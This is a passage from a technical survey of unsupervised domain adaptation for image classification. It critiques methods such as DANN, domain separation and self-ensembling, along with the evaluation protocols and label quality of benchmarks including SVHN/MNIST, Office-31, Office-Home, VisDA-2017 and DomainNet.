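DANN pushes the source and target features to look alike. Bousmalis and colleagues worried that such shared features could still pick up noise specific to one domain, so they gave each domain a separate place to store what is peculiar to it. Their domain separation network has five parts to its training:

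1. A shared encoder turns every image into a vector of shared features. Each domain also has a private encoder, which produces a second vector meant for things like background and colour.
2. A decoder adds the two vectors and tries to rebuild the image. The reconstruction loss ignores any error that is the same at every pixel, so the network need not get the overall brightness right.
3. A difference loss discourages the two encoders from storing the same information.
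4. A similarity loss makes the shared features of the two domains alike. It can be DANN's adversarial loss or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages of the features after a nonlinear transformation.
5. A classifier learns the source labels from the shared features alone.

Training minimizes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{difference}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}}$$

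For each domain, the difference loss is $\lVert H_c^\top H_p \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $H_c^\top H_p$. The rows of $H_c$ and $H_p$ are the shared and private features of the images in a batch, so an entry of the product is large if one shared feature and one private feature tend to be large on the same images.

The table shows the results on SVHN to MNIST. CORAL is an older method that matches the correlations between features.

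| Method | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.2% | 0% |
| CORAL | 63.1% | 10% |
| DANN | 70.7% | 29% |
| MMD | 71.1% | 30% |
| Domain separation with MMD | 72.2% | 32% |
| Domain separation with DANN | 82.7% | 58% |
| Target-only | 99.5% | 100% |

For the best method, the last column comes from

$$\frac{82.7 - 59.2}{99.5 - 59.2} = \frac{23.5}{40.3} \approx 0.58$$

Domain separation added twelve points to DANN but only one to MMD, so its benefit depends heavily on which similarity loss is used. The difference loss contributed little, since the best version still scored 80.5% without it, about ten points above plain DANN. Most of the improvement must come from the private encoders and the reconstruction, or from how they interact with adversarial training.

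The share of the gap closed also depends on how good the source-only model is. Ganin and Lempitsky first reported that DANN raised accuracy from 59.2% to 71.1%, which closes about 29% of the gap. Bousmalis and colleagues quote later published figures for the same method, 54.9% without adaptation and 73.8% with it, which close 42% if the target-only model scores 99.5%. With the original baseline of 59.2%, an adapted accuracy of 73.8% would have closed only 36%. Nearly half of the increase from 29% to 42% therefore came from a worse source-only model.

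### A thousand labelled digits

Bousmalis and colleagues used the labels of 1,000 MNIST training images to choose the settings for every method. They had tried reverse validation, a way to choose settings without target labels, but its scores did not always agree with test accuracy. They concede that anyone who has target labels could be expected to train on them.

Their defence is that some labelled target data are unsuitable for training. For example, researchers can attach printed barcodes called AprilTags to an object so that a camera can record its exact pose. A network trained on these photographs might learn to infer the pose from the barcodes instead of from the object. Researchers can still test the network on the labelled photographs and adapt it on unlabelled ones without barcodes.

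This is a good reason for pose estimation, but it doesn't apply to MNIST, which has no barcodes. A small network trained directly on those 1,000 labelled digits would probably beat 82.7%. The comparison between methods is still informative because they all used the same labels. The absolute accuracy is less informative, and Bousmalis and colleagues treat performance with these labels as an upper bound on what a good label-free selection rule could achieve.

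*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that choosing the model with the lowest source error works poorly on SVHN to MNIST because the two domains look so different.

### Self-ensembling

French and colleagues nearly closed the gap with a method that has no domain classifier. They started from mean teacher, a technique for learning from a mostly unlabeled dataset. It trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher.

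1. The student learns from labelled source images in the usual way.
2. Both copies classify each target image, but each sees it with different random noise and small shifts, and with different units switched off. The student learns to reduce the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the teacher's.
3. If the teacher's highest probability is below 0.968, the image does not count towards this loss. The threshold keeps doubtful predictions from misleading the student.
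4. After each step, the teacher's weights $t$ move slightly towards the student's weights $s$, by the rule $t_i = 0.99\,t_{i-1} + 0.01\,s_i$. The teacher is thus an average of recent students and changes more smoothly than any of them.

If the teacher recognizes a clearly written 7, the student learns to predict the same label for shifted and noisy versions of it. This helps the student recognize other 7s that resemble those versions, and the label spreads through the target data. French and colleagues also normalize source and target batches separately inside the network, so that the two domains' features have a similar average and spread.

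On SVHN to MNIST, this method reached 99.3% accuracy, against 99.6% for the target-only model, or 74 errors against 41 on 10,000 test images. The researchers chose the final checkpoint without labels, by taking the epoch (one pass through the data) in which the largest share of target images passed the confidence threshold.

Data augmentation, which means making random changes to training images that leave their labels correct, was important to this result. The best version used shifts of up to two pixels and random affine distortions, which stretch and slant the digit. With only random noise added to the pixels, average accuracy was 93.3%, with a standard deviation of almost six percentage points over five runs.

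Augmentation also raised the source-only model from 66.5% to 71.7%, above the 70.7% that Bousmalis and colleagues measured for DANN. *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.7% and 70.3% for unadapted networks. Published source-only scores on this task range from about 55% to 72%. That spread is wider than the gain from many adaptation methods, so comparing an adapted score from one paper with a baseline from another reveals little about the method.

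### The opposite direction

DANN failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. Its accuracy stayed at about 25%, no better than without adaptation, and Ganin and Lempitsky knew of no unsupervised method that could do the task. French and colleagues list a published result of 35.7% for DANN, so it may not fail completely in every implementation, but that accuracy is still far from usable.

Ganin and Lempitsky attribute the asymmetry to the variety of the source data. SVHN digits vary widely in colour, background and size, so a network trained on them can classify plain MNIST digits comparatively easily. When they plotted the features of such a network, SVHN and MNIST images were fairly well mixed, whereas the features of a network trained on MNIST separated the two strongly. MNIST digits are uniform in size and brightness, and training on them does not teach a network to ignore backgrounds.

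Self-ensembling also failed at first. French and colleagues noticed that the SVHN test error fell early in training and then rose to high values. They recorded the network's predictions after every epoch and found that it was assigning more and more images to the digit 1, the most common class in SVHN. By the end, it had learned to distinguish MNIST from SVHN and to label nearly every SVHN image a 1.

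The training objective allows this because the student only has to match the teacher's predictions on target images, and two networks that both predict "1" for every image match perfectly. French and colleagues suspect that the greater number of 1s pushed the networks towards predicting "1", because agreement on a common class gets more reinforcement. They began their diagnosis with labelled test data, but a user without labels could have spotted the same problem by counting the predictions for each digit.

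They added a class-balance loss. For each batch of target images, let $m_c$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $c$. With $C$ classes, the loss compares these averages with equal shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left[\tfrac{1}{C}\log m_c + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)\log(1-m_c)\right]$$

The class-balance loss is lowest when every $m_c$ equals $1/C$, which is 0.1 for digits, and grows without limit as the network's predictions concentrate in one class. French and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.005 and reduce it further when few images pass the confidence threshold. The loss pushes the network to predict each digit equally often, although the digits in SVHN are only roughly balanced. They expect it to do harm when the target classes are very unequal in size.

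The class-balance loss stabilized training, but accuracy with shifts and affine distortions still reached only 37%. The remaining improvement came from augmentation designed for this pair of datasets. It randomly turned MNIST images into negatives, multiplied the intensities by a factor between 0.25 and 1.5, and added an offset between −0.5 and 0.5. For example, the negative of a white stroke (1) on a black background (0) is a stroke of 0 on a background of 1. Multiplying by 0.5 and adding 0.2 then gives a stroke of 0.2 on a background of 0.7, which is a dark digit on a light grey background. With these changes, self-ensembling reached 97.0%, against 97.2% for a target-only model with the same augmentation.

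### How much of the gain is adaptation

French and colleagues also trained source-only models with each kind of augmentation, so their results show how much each component adds on MNIST to SVHN.

| Augmentation | Source-only | Self-ensembling |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts and affine distortions | 28.7% | 37.5% |
| Also intensity changes designed for SVHN | 62.0% | 97.0% |

Accuracy rises from 28.7% to 97.0%, a gain of 68 points. The intensity changes alone add 33 points with no target images in training, and self-ensembling alone adds 9. The other 26 appear only when the two are combined. Self-ensembling can spread correct labels through the target data, but only if the model already gets enough of them right. Here the model reached that starting point through the designer's knowledge, which was built into the intensity changes.

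The share of the gap closed does not show this dependence. Self-ensembling closes more than 99% of the gap between its own source-only and target-only models with the special augmentation, but 13% with the general augmentation.

The rules allow looking at unlabelled target images, and a real user could do it too. French and colleagues say they chose the intensity ranges to match the variation in SVHN. But this means the 97% measures the method together with the work of a person who studied the target and could describe the difference in terms of brightness, so it is weak evidence about shifts that are harder to describe. The computer-generated images of numbers raise the same issue, because Ganin and Lempitsky built knowledge of SVHN into the source dataset.

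A general method can score above 37%. Wang and colleagues combined self-ensembling with adversarial alignment, using milder random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, and no negatives. Here too the combination did much better than either part alone, scoring 83.7% on MNIST to SVHN, compared with 48.7% for alignment and 32.8% for their version of self-ensembling. However, they chose the loss weights for each task by accuracy on the target test set, so they describe their results as upper bounds.

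They also found a likely reason that alignment alone falls short. Two runs of the same adversarial model with the same settings made different mistakes, one mostly on 7s and 8s and the other on 3s and 7s. The adversarial loss only requires the target features as a whole to resemble the source features, so it can match a group of target digits to the wrong source class.

### Between MNIST and USPS

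MNIST and USPS both consist of greyscale handwritten digits, and ordinary augmentation removes much of the difference between them. French and colleagues compared their augmented source-only model with five published adaptation methods. The model scored 96.3% from MNIST to USPS, where the best of the five scored 95.0%. It scored 92.0% from USPS to MNIST, behind only SBADA-GAN, which translates images of each domain into the style of the other and scored 97.6%.

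With only random noise added, the source-only model had scored 82.0% and 77.6% on these tasks. The shifts and distortions that raised its scores use no information specific to the target, only the fact that a slightly slanted digit keeps its label. The older methods used different networks and might also have improved with the same augmentation. Still, comparing an augmented, adapted model with an unaugmented baseline does not show how much of the gain is due to adaptation.

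The USPS test set is also small. At 96% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points, so the 1.2-point lead on the MNIST-to-USPS task is slight.

### The digit tasks since 2018

Wang and colleagues reported 99.5% on SVHN to MNIST in 2018, which leaves almost nothing to gain in the standard setting. Later methods often score lower, such as Wang and Deng's at 97.5%. *VirDA* (2025), which keeps a pretrained network fixed and learns changes to its input images, reached 93.0%, though it has a different aim, since it trains only 0.2 million parameters. Neither paper's comparison table includes French and colleagues, so a reader could easily mistake the top score in either table for the best known result. The *VirDA* table also gives DANN 84.2% on this task, more than thirteen points above the run by Bousmalis and colleagues.

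Reducing the target data is one way to make the task hard again. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) allows only 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. From SVHN to MNIST, the source-only model scored 59.6%, and DANN scored 66.0% with 100 images per class and 61.2% with 10. A version of MMD scored 50.0% and 48.3% in the same settings, both below the source-only model.

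The paper's own method trains several classifiers on random samples of the source, then trains a final model to do well under the least favourable mixture of their predictions and small changes to the target features. Its best version scored 94.4% and 91.3%. All methods used ten labelled target images per class to choose settings, the same number per class as the unlabelled images they adapted to in the harder case. When the researchers tuned their method without target labels, it scored 92.9% and 85.1%. These scores are still far above DANN's and are a better guide to what a user without labels could expect.

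These comparisons have largely dropped the hard direction, MNIST to SVHN. Wang and Deng, *VirDA* and *Distributionally Robust Classification* all omit it and report SVHN to MNIST and the two tasks between MNIST and USPS. *VirDA*'s average of 94.8% on "Digits" therefore covers only directions in which adaptation was already known to work. Other fields also still use SVHN to MNIST as a quick test. For instance, *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification* (2026) uses it to study image transmission.

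Target accuracy also doesn't show how well the adapted model still works on the source. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) re-ran ADDA, which first trains a network on the source and then trains a second feature extractor for target images. ADDA improved target accuracy on every pair except USPS to SVHN, but it always lowered source accuracy. The drop was about one point at most when the source was MNIST or USPS. With SVHN as the source, it was 50 points on one task and 9 on the other. Keeping both feature extractors avoids this loss only when each image's domain is known, so it doesn't help a system that receives house numbers and handwriting mixed together.

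## Office-31

For photographs of everyday objects, researchers have mostly tested adaptation on Office-31, often called Office. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010), in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, collected it to study a problem that an office robot might face when it learns objects from pictures on the web and then has to recognize them in a real room through its own camera.

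The dataset has 31 classes, mostly office objects such as keyboards, staplers and filing cabinets, in three domains:

| Domain | Images | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2,817 | Product pictures from Amazon.com, usually with studio lighting and one standard viewpoint |
| DSLR | 498 | Sharp photographs from a digital single-lens reflex camera, five objects per class |
| Webcam | 795 | Noisy pictures of 640 × 480 pixels with colour errors, showing the same five objects per class |

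The three domains add up to 4,110 images, but some papers give the total as 4,652. Saenko and colleagues report that figure for their whole database, and the dataset's web page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, repeats it. The larger figure seems to include extra pictures of 17 specific products, such as a can of instant coffee, that the 31-class benchmark leaves out. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) lists 4,652 beside three domain sizes that add up to 4,110.

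### Six tasks, two of them easy

Office-31's three domains make six transfer tasks, two of which hardly need adaptation. *Adaptiope* (Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, 2021) reports results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained only on the source domain. Accuracy was 96.3% from DSLR to webcam and 99.1% from webcam to DSLR, but ranged from 62.6% to 81.8% on the four tasks that involve Amazon.

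The two easy tasks show the same objects in source and target. For example, Bousmalis and colleagues report that the DSLR domain has 12 photographs of five backpacks, and the webcam domain has 29 of the same five in similar poses. A model can score well by recognizing those five bags, without learning what backpacks have in common. Saenko and colleagues chose this overlap because they wanted one pair of domains that differed mainly in the camera.

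In 2010 a change of camera was a serious obstacle. Saenko and colleagues converted each picture to greyscale, described its distinctive spots with the SURF method, sorted these descriptions into 800 types and counted how often each type occurred. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, then scored 14% from webcam to DSLR and 25% in the other direction. Features from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, later removed most of the difficulty.

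Averaging over all six tasks understates how much adaptation helps on the hard ones. The best method that Ringwald and Stiefelhagen tested raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 90.6%, a gain of 10.8 points. On the four tasks that involve Amazon, the average gain was 15.3 points.

The repeated objects also make the scores less certain. The DSLR domain's 498 images show only 155 different objects. At 93% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±2.2 points if the images were independent, but it is closer to ±4 points if a model tends to get all the pictures of an object right or all of them wrong.

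### From sampled labels to full domains

In their main experiment, Saenko and colleagues gave the learner some target labels:

1. Draw 20 labelled images per class if the source is Amazon, or 8 per class if it is DSLR or webcam.
2. Add 3 labelled images per class from the target.
3. Train on these, test on other target images, and average the accuracy over several random draws.

With Amazon as the source, the learner gets 620 source labels, less than a quarter of the domain, and 93 target labels. (With DSLR as the source the rule cannot be followed exactly, because that domain has only seven pictures of rulers.)

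From these labels, Saenko and colleagues learned a new distance between images,

$$d_W(x,y) = (x-y)^\top W (x-y),$$

by choosing the matrix $W$ so that a source image and a target image are close if they share a class and far apart if they do not. On Amazon to webcam, nearest neighbours scored 3% with source labels alone, which is what random guessing gives with 31 classes. They scored 43% with the 93 target labels alone. The better of two versions of the learned distance reached 48%, so most of that accuracy was available without any source data.

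In *Deep Domain Confusion*, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) compared seven methods with and without the 93 target labels. On Amazon to webcam, the labels raised accuracy by 19 to 31 points. The geodesic flow kernel, an older method that works on fixed features, scored 46.4% with the labels and 15.0% without. The paper's own method, which fine-tunes a pretrained network while using MMD to bring the average source and target features together, scored 84.1% with the labels and 59.4% without.

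Both sets of results appeared under the name Office, and other researchers mixed them up. Ganin and Lempitsky compared DANN, which used no target labels, with five older methods whose scores match those Tzeng and colleagues obtained with target labels. The comparison listed 67.3% for DANN and 46.4% for the geodesic flow kernel. The kernel's score without target labels was 15.0%, so the comparison understated DANN's lead.

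Ganin and Lempitsky used a sample of the source labels but adapted on the whole unlabelled target domain. Later work also used every source label, a protocol that became known as "fully-transductive". *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) describes it as the standard for unsupervised adaptation. The table shows how much the protocol and the backbone affect accuracy on Amazon to webcam. The first five rows use AlexNet, an early deep network, or a close variant of it.

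| Model | Backbone | Source labels | Target data used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep domain confusion | AlexNet | 620 | 93 labels and unlabelled images | 84.1% |
| Deep domain confusion | AlexNet | 620 | unlabelled images | 59.4% |
| Deep domain confusion | AlexNet | 2,817 | unlabelled images | 61.8% |
| DANN | AlexNet | 620 | unlabelled images | 67.3% |
| DANN | AlexNet | 2,817 | unlabelled images | 73.0% |
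| Source-only | ResNet-50 | 2,817 | none | 75.1% |

DANN's accuracy is almost six points higher when all the source labels are used. Changing the backbone matters even more, since ResNet-50 without adaptation scores higher than DANN with AlexNet. A reader who compares only the accuracies could conclude that deep domain confusion beats DANN by 17 points, or that adaptation does harm.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) still uses the sampled protocol, with three target labels per class. It compares its results with those of unsupervised methods but notes that the protocols differ.

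Papers also define accuracy differently. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) computes accuracy for each class and then averages over the classes, because the classes differ in size. Suppose a target has 100 images of one class and 7 of another, and a model classifies all of the first correctly and none of the second. Its accuracy is 93% over all images but 50% averaged over classes.

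### Office-Caltech

A smaller version, Office-Caltech, keeps the ten classes that Office-31 shares with Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs, and adds Caltech as a fourth domain. It has 2,533 images, according to *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021), and its four domains make twelve transfer tasks. Random guessing scores about 10% on Office-Caltech and 3% on Office-31, so accuracies on the two are not comparable.

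*Domain Adaptation Project*, a web page by some of the creators of Office-31 and their colleagues, provides SURF counts for every image and 20 fixed splits into training and test data. The splits follow the early protocol, with 20 or 8 source labels and 3 target labels per class. Because the features and splits are fixed, a difference between two methods' results must come from the methods or their settings. But the fixed features cannot be used to test a network that learns its own features from the images.

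Once pretrained networks became common, papers used Office-Caltech with other inputs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Graph Transduction Games* (2019) uses both SURF counts and features from a pretrained ResNet-50. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Residual Transfer Networks* (2016) gives older methods fixed features from a pretrained network but trains newer methods on the images themselves. Part of the newer methods' advantage could therefore come from fine-tuning the network rather than from adaptation.

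### Why one group left Office out

Bousmalis and colleagues left Office-31 out of their 2016 experiments because its domains differ in which objects they show and from which angle. The domains also differ in cameras and backgrounds, but the researchers welcome those differences, which they call low-level. The backpack class contains two laptops, and some classes show their object in only one pose. Bousmalis and colleagues also mention a motorcycle class that contains other things. Office-31 has no such class, so they may mean the bike helmet class, which includes motorcycle helmets in the Amazon domain.

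They also object to pretraining on ImageNet, which they say effectively adds another source domain. *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* (2013) reports that 16 of the 31 Office classes are among the 1,000 in the standard ImageNet task.

These are good reasons to doubt what an Office score measures. They also suit the method Bousmalis and colleagues were proposing, which assumes that source and target differ mainly in low-level ways. Many real pairs of datasets violate this assumption, and results on digits and traffic signs say little about how well the method would work on them.

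### An audit of the Amazon pictures

Researchers were still using Office-31 in 2020. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen looked at 14 papers on unsupervised adaptation from that year's CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found that 78% reported results on the dataset. They also examined the dataset for faults and found most of them in the Amazon domain, whose images were downloaded automatically.

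Some images do not show the object, such as an extended-warranty icon from a product page. Others are mislabelled, including a laptop labelled as a backpack. The domain also contains 71 exact duplicates, about 2.5% of its images.

Many images show objects from several classes but have only one label. A product photograph labeled "desktop computer" may also include a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, and the monitor may fill most of the frame. If a model predicts "monitor" for that image, the prediction counts as an error even though the image contains one.

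Some classes also cover different things in different domains. "Desk chair" means an office chair in the DSLR and webcam pictures but many kinds of seat in the Amazon ones. The bike helmet class includes motorcycle helmets only in the Amazon pictures. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen argue that this goes beyond ordinary domain shift and amounts to a new class. A model trained on labelled webcam pictures has no labelled examples of motorcycle helmets as bike helmets, and unlabelled Amazon pictures don't provide that information.

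Class sizes also vary widely, from 7 to 100 images per class in a domain, so a model can misclassify every image in a small class and lose little overall accuracy. Some Amazon pictures show the product in a real room instead of on a white background. When Amazon is the source, these pictures are labelled examples that resemble the target, which makes the task easier than intended.

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen expected bad images to matter much more in the target domain than in the source domain, because a network can learn a class despite some wrong training labels, but a wrong test label makes a correct prediction count as an error. To check this, they created Refurbished Office-31, which replaces 834 of the 2,817 Amazon images with new product pictures from the same shop and leaves the other two domains unchanged.

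### Before and after cleaning

They ran four adaptation methods on both versions, three times each. CAN (contrastive adaptation network) groups target images into clusters and uses MMD to bring matching classes together and push different ones apart. SymNet trains separate source and target classifiers against each other. RSDA adds a safeguard against wrong guesses about target labels. They combined it with DANN and with MSTN, which extends DANN by also aligning class centres.

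| Method | Average, original | Average, refurbished | Webcam to Amazon, original | Webcam to Amazon, refurbished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 79.8% | 83.2% | 63.9% | 74.1% |
| RSDA with DANN | 88.5% | 93.2% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| RSDA with MSTN | 90.6% | 94.9% | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| SymNet | 88.2% | 93.5% | 72.0% | 89.2% |
| CAN | 90.1% | 94.8% | 75.1% | 90.9% |

The four methods gained between 4.3 and 5.3 points on average. All of this gain came from the two tasks with Amazon as the target, where gains ranged from 14.2 to 17.2 points, with the largest from SymNet on webcam to Amazon. With Amazon as the source, seven of the eight adapted scores fell by at most 2.7 points, and the eighth rose by 0.2. Removing pictures taken in real rooms could explain these losses, since it made the source less like the target.

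Cleaning hardly changed which methods looked best. RSDA with MSTN stayed first. SymNet and RSDA with DANN swapped places, but they were 0.3 points apart before and after, and the standard deviation over three runs was as high as 0.5.

The gap between directions nearly disappeared on the refurbished data. RSDA with MSTN scored 94.9% from Amazon to webcam and 78.3% from webcam to Amazon on the original data, but 92.2% and 93.0% on the refurbished data. Researchers had looked for the reason for the gap in the source domains. *Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023), for example, observes that DSLR and webcam have the fewest labelled images and that their pictures have backgrounds, which Amazon's lack. Neither fact changed when Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced the Amazon images, so much of the apparent difficulty of transfer to Amazon must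 have come from the test pictures and their labels.

### Could the new pictures simply be easier?

Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced the faulty images instead of correcting their labels, so both the pictures and the labels changed. They tried to match the original distribution, and they infer that they succeeded because results were similar when Amazon was the source domain. This is weak evidence, because an easy picture of a stapler may be just as useful for training as a hard one.

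Replacing 834 of the 4,110 images raised the average width of the whole set from 418 to 556 pixels, so the new pictures must be about 680 pixels wider on average than those they replaced. Networks usually shrink images before classifying them, so the extra pixels may not help directly, but pictures from newer listings could also be cleaner or better lit.

At least some of the replaced images could be classified. RSDA with MSTN classified 78.3% of the original Amazon domain correctly, or about 2,206 images. Even if it made no mistakes on the 1,983 images that were kept, it must have matched the original label on over 220 of the 834 that were replaced. Some of those were presumably duplicates with correct labels.

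The errors on individual classes, again for RSDA with MSTN from webcam to Amazon, suggest that the refurbishment fixed faulty images but may also have removed hard ones. The method recognized 37% of desktop computers in the original data and called another 23% monitors. It recognized 94% in the refurbished data, as one would expect if the old pictures showed both objects. For staplers, accuracy rose from 18% to 79%. The most common mistake had been to call them hole punches, which Ringwald and Stiefelhagen blame on wrong labels and unrecognizable images in both classes. But staplers and hole punches look alike, so some of the old pictures may have been hard examples with correct labels, and replacing those would make the test easier. Accuracy fell from 73% to 67% for pens and from 78% to 69% for tape dispensers.

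A simple model helps to compare the two explanations. Suppose a fraction $\eta$ of the original images have labels that no sensible classifier would predict, and that the new images are otherwise no easier or harder. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} = (1-\eta) \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{refurbished}}$$

Bad labels then lower a good model's score more than a poor model's, because the good model would have classified more of those images correctly. The results fit this pattern. From webcam to Amazon, the source-only model gained 10.2 points and the adapted models gained 14.7 to 17.2. If the new pictures were merely easier, we might expect the source-only model to gain at least as much, since it had more errors left to fix.

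For the five models on the two tasks with Amazon as target, the ratio of original to refurbished accuracy lies between 0.81 and 0.86, which puts $\eta$ between 14% and 19%. That is roughly 390 to 540 images, or about half to two thirds of those replaced. The estimate is rough because the adapted models also train on the unlabelled target images, so clearer pictures could help them in training as well as in testing.

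Bad labels are therefore probably the main cause of the gain, but easier pictures may account for part of it. Scoring the 1,983 unchanged images separately would help separate the two effects, as would correcting the original images' labels and accepting any clearly visible object as a correct answer.

### Modern Office-31 and Adaptiope

The best method reached 94.9% after cleaning, leaving little room for improvement, so Ringwald and Stiefelhagen built two harder benchmarks. Modern Office-31 keeps the 31 classes, the refurbished Amazon pictures and the webcam pictures, but replaces DSLR with 3,100 computer-generated images, which removes the pair of domains that show the same objects. The average for source-only models drops to 46.1%. The new version also separates the four adaptation methods much better. They range from 78.6% to 86.9%, whereas they were only 2.4 points apart on the original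 dataset.

Adaptiope is larger, with 123 classes and 100 images per class in each of three domains, or 36,900 images in all. The product pictures come from Amazon listings, the real-life pictures from customer reviews on the same site, and the synthetic images are renderings of 3D models without surface textures. The researchers checked the photographs by hand and cropped or replaced any that showed objects from more than one class.

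| Method | Average over six tasks | Synthetic to real life |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 35.5% | 2.0% |
| RSDA with DANN | 60.2% | 37.0% |
| RSDA with MSTN | 64.2% | 44.6% |
| SymNet | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| CAN | 75.2% | 60.7% |

CAN and RSDA with MSTN scored almost the same on Office-31, but here they are 11 points apart. CAN's accuracy on the hardest task, synthetic to real life, stayed below 65% even with larger or more complicated backbones.

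Adaptiope fixes the label errors but keeps other weaknesses. Each synthetic class consists of 20 views of each of just five models, so its objects are no more varied than those in the DSLR domain. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen avoided ImageNet classes where they could, but they included all 31 Office classes and so kept much of the earlier overlap with ImageNet. Equal class sizes make every class count equally, but they also rule out label shift, as they do in the Amazon reviews. Adaptiope's photographs also exclude, by design, scenes with several objects, which a real camera will often capture.

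### Office-31 after the audit

*Learning to Discover Knowledge* (2024) still calls the original dataset the most widely used benchmark for visual domain adaptation. Researchers also use it to study new questions, such as how to adapt when some of the source labels are wrong. That paper tests this with an artificial error rate of 40% and a target that contains only ten of the classes.

*Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024) also adds label errors at a rate of 40%. It changes each label with a fixed probability to one of the other classes, all equally likely. It describes Office-31 as "inherently clean", three years after the audit, and tests on the original version, on Office-Home and on a set of web images, but not on Adaptiope. The Amazon domain already contains errors, so its true error rate is probably above 40%. Those existing errors mostly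 confuse objects that look alike or appear together, whereas the random noise relabels a computer as a mug as often as it relabels it as a monitor.

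## Office-Home, VisDA-2017 and DomainNet, and what pretrained models bring to them

Office-31 has only 4,110 images, too few to train a deep network from scratch. In 2017 and 2018, researchers built three larger suites, which are now standard benchmarks alongside it.

| Suite | Domains | Classes | Images | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real world | 65 | 15,588 | accuracy |
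| VisDA-2017 | synthetic images and two sets of real ones | 12 | 280,157 | mean per-class accuracy |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | about 600,000 | accuracy |
| DomainNet-126 (a cleaned subset) | clipart, painting, real, sketch | 126 | about 145,000 | accuracy |

### Gathering the images

Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) built Office-Home from images on the public web for *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Art and real-world photographs came from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr, clipart from clipart sites, and product pictures from Amazon. The researchers filtered the images by hand for quality, size and content, leaving 15 to 99 per class in each domain. Using each of the four domains as the source for each of the other three gives twelve transfer tasks.

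Such small classes make the target-only score a weaker upper reference point. A linear classifier trained and tested on the real-world domain, using features from an ImageNet-pretrained network, scored 59.7%. Venkateswara and colleagues' adaptation method scored 60.7% on the same domain with labels only for product pictures. The comparison is not quite fair, because they fine-tuned the adapted network but kept the linear classifier's features fixed. Still, an adapted score close to the target-only score may reflect a shortage of target labels more than successful adaptation.

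VisDA-2017 comes from a public challenge on adapting models from computer graphics to photographs. Peng, Usman and colleagues (*VisDA*, 2017) rendered 152,397 images of 1,907 3D models from 20 camera angles under four light directions. They also created two real-image domains by cropping 55,388 objects from Microsoft COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and 72,372 objects from YouTube videos. Entrants could tune their settings on the COCO labels but had to adapt to the YouTube images without labels.

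The organisers wanted to stop teams from tuning on the labels used to score them. Some teams did it anyway by submitting repeatedly to the test server and combining their best models. Peng and colleagues estimate that doing the same would have raised one of their own baselines from 58% to about 80%.

Most of VisDA-2017's original design has since fallen out of use. In *COSMO*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) adapt to the COCO images and score on them, which they describe as the standard protocol. *Contradistinguisher* (2020) adapts to the COCO images but scores on the YouTube ones. Readers of VisDA results therefore have to check which real images the researchers used.

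The organisers also left out crops less than 70 pixels high or wide. When they put 35,591 of these back into the COCO domain, an adapted network's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 47.7%.

DomainNet is the largest of the three suites. Peng, Huang and colleagues built it for *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) because methods had reached accuracies of about 90% on Office-31, 99% on digits and 92% on VisDA. For five of the six domains, they typed a class name and a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", into image search engines. Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours checking the 1.2 million results, and the researchers kept the 423,500 images that two annotators both accepted. The sixth domain, quickdraw, has 500 doodles per class, drawn by players of an online drawing game.

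These counts add up to 596,000 images, but the same paper gives a total of 569,010 elsewhere, and *Ultra-Light Test-Time Adaptation for Vision–Language Models* (Kim, 2025) lists 586,575.

DomainNet's labels were checked, but *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy* (2019) describes those of some domains and classes as "very noisy" and keeps only four domains and 126 classes. It uses seven transfer tasks and concentrates on targets other than real photographs. Li and colleagues use all twelve tasks in this subset. Their method scores 92.7% on the three tasks with real photographs as the target and 85.1% overall, so averages over seven tasks are not comparable with averages over twelve.

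### The ceiling on VisDA

A perfect score on VisDA is probably out of reach because many of the real images have wrong or ambiguous labels. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found trucks labelled as cars, unrecognisable blurs, and a picture of a horse in front of a car, labelled only as a car. The photographs in the knife class mostly show kitchen knives, while the synthetic images include cleavers and axes.

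Networks trained and tested within a single domain give an estimate of the ceiling on accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 99.8% on the synthetic images but 94.7% on the real ones, where the larger ResNet-101 reached 95.8%. The synthetic domain has almost three times as many images, so the networks can't be doing worse on the real images because there are more of them. Some of the remaining errors may be on hard pictures with correct labels, since the larger network gained about one percentage point.

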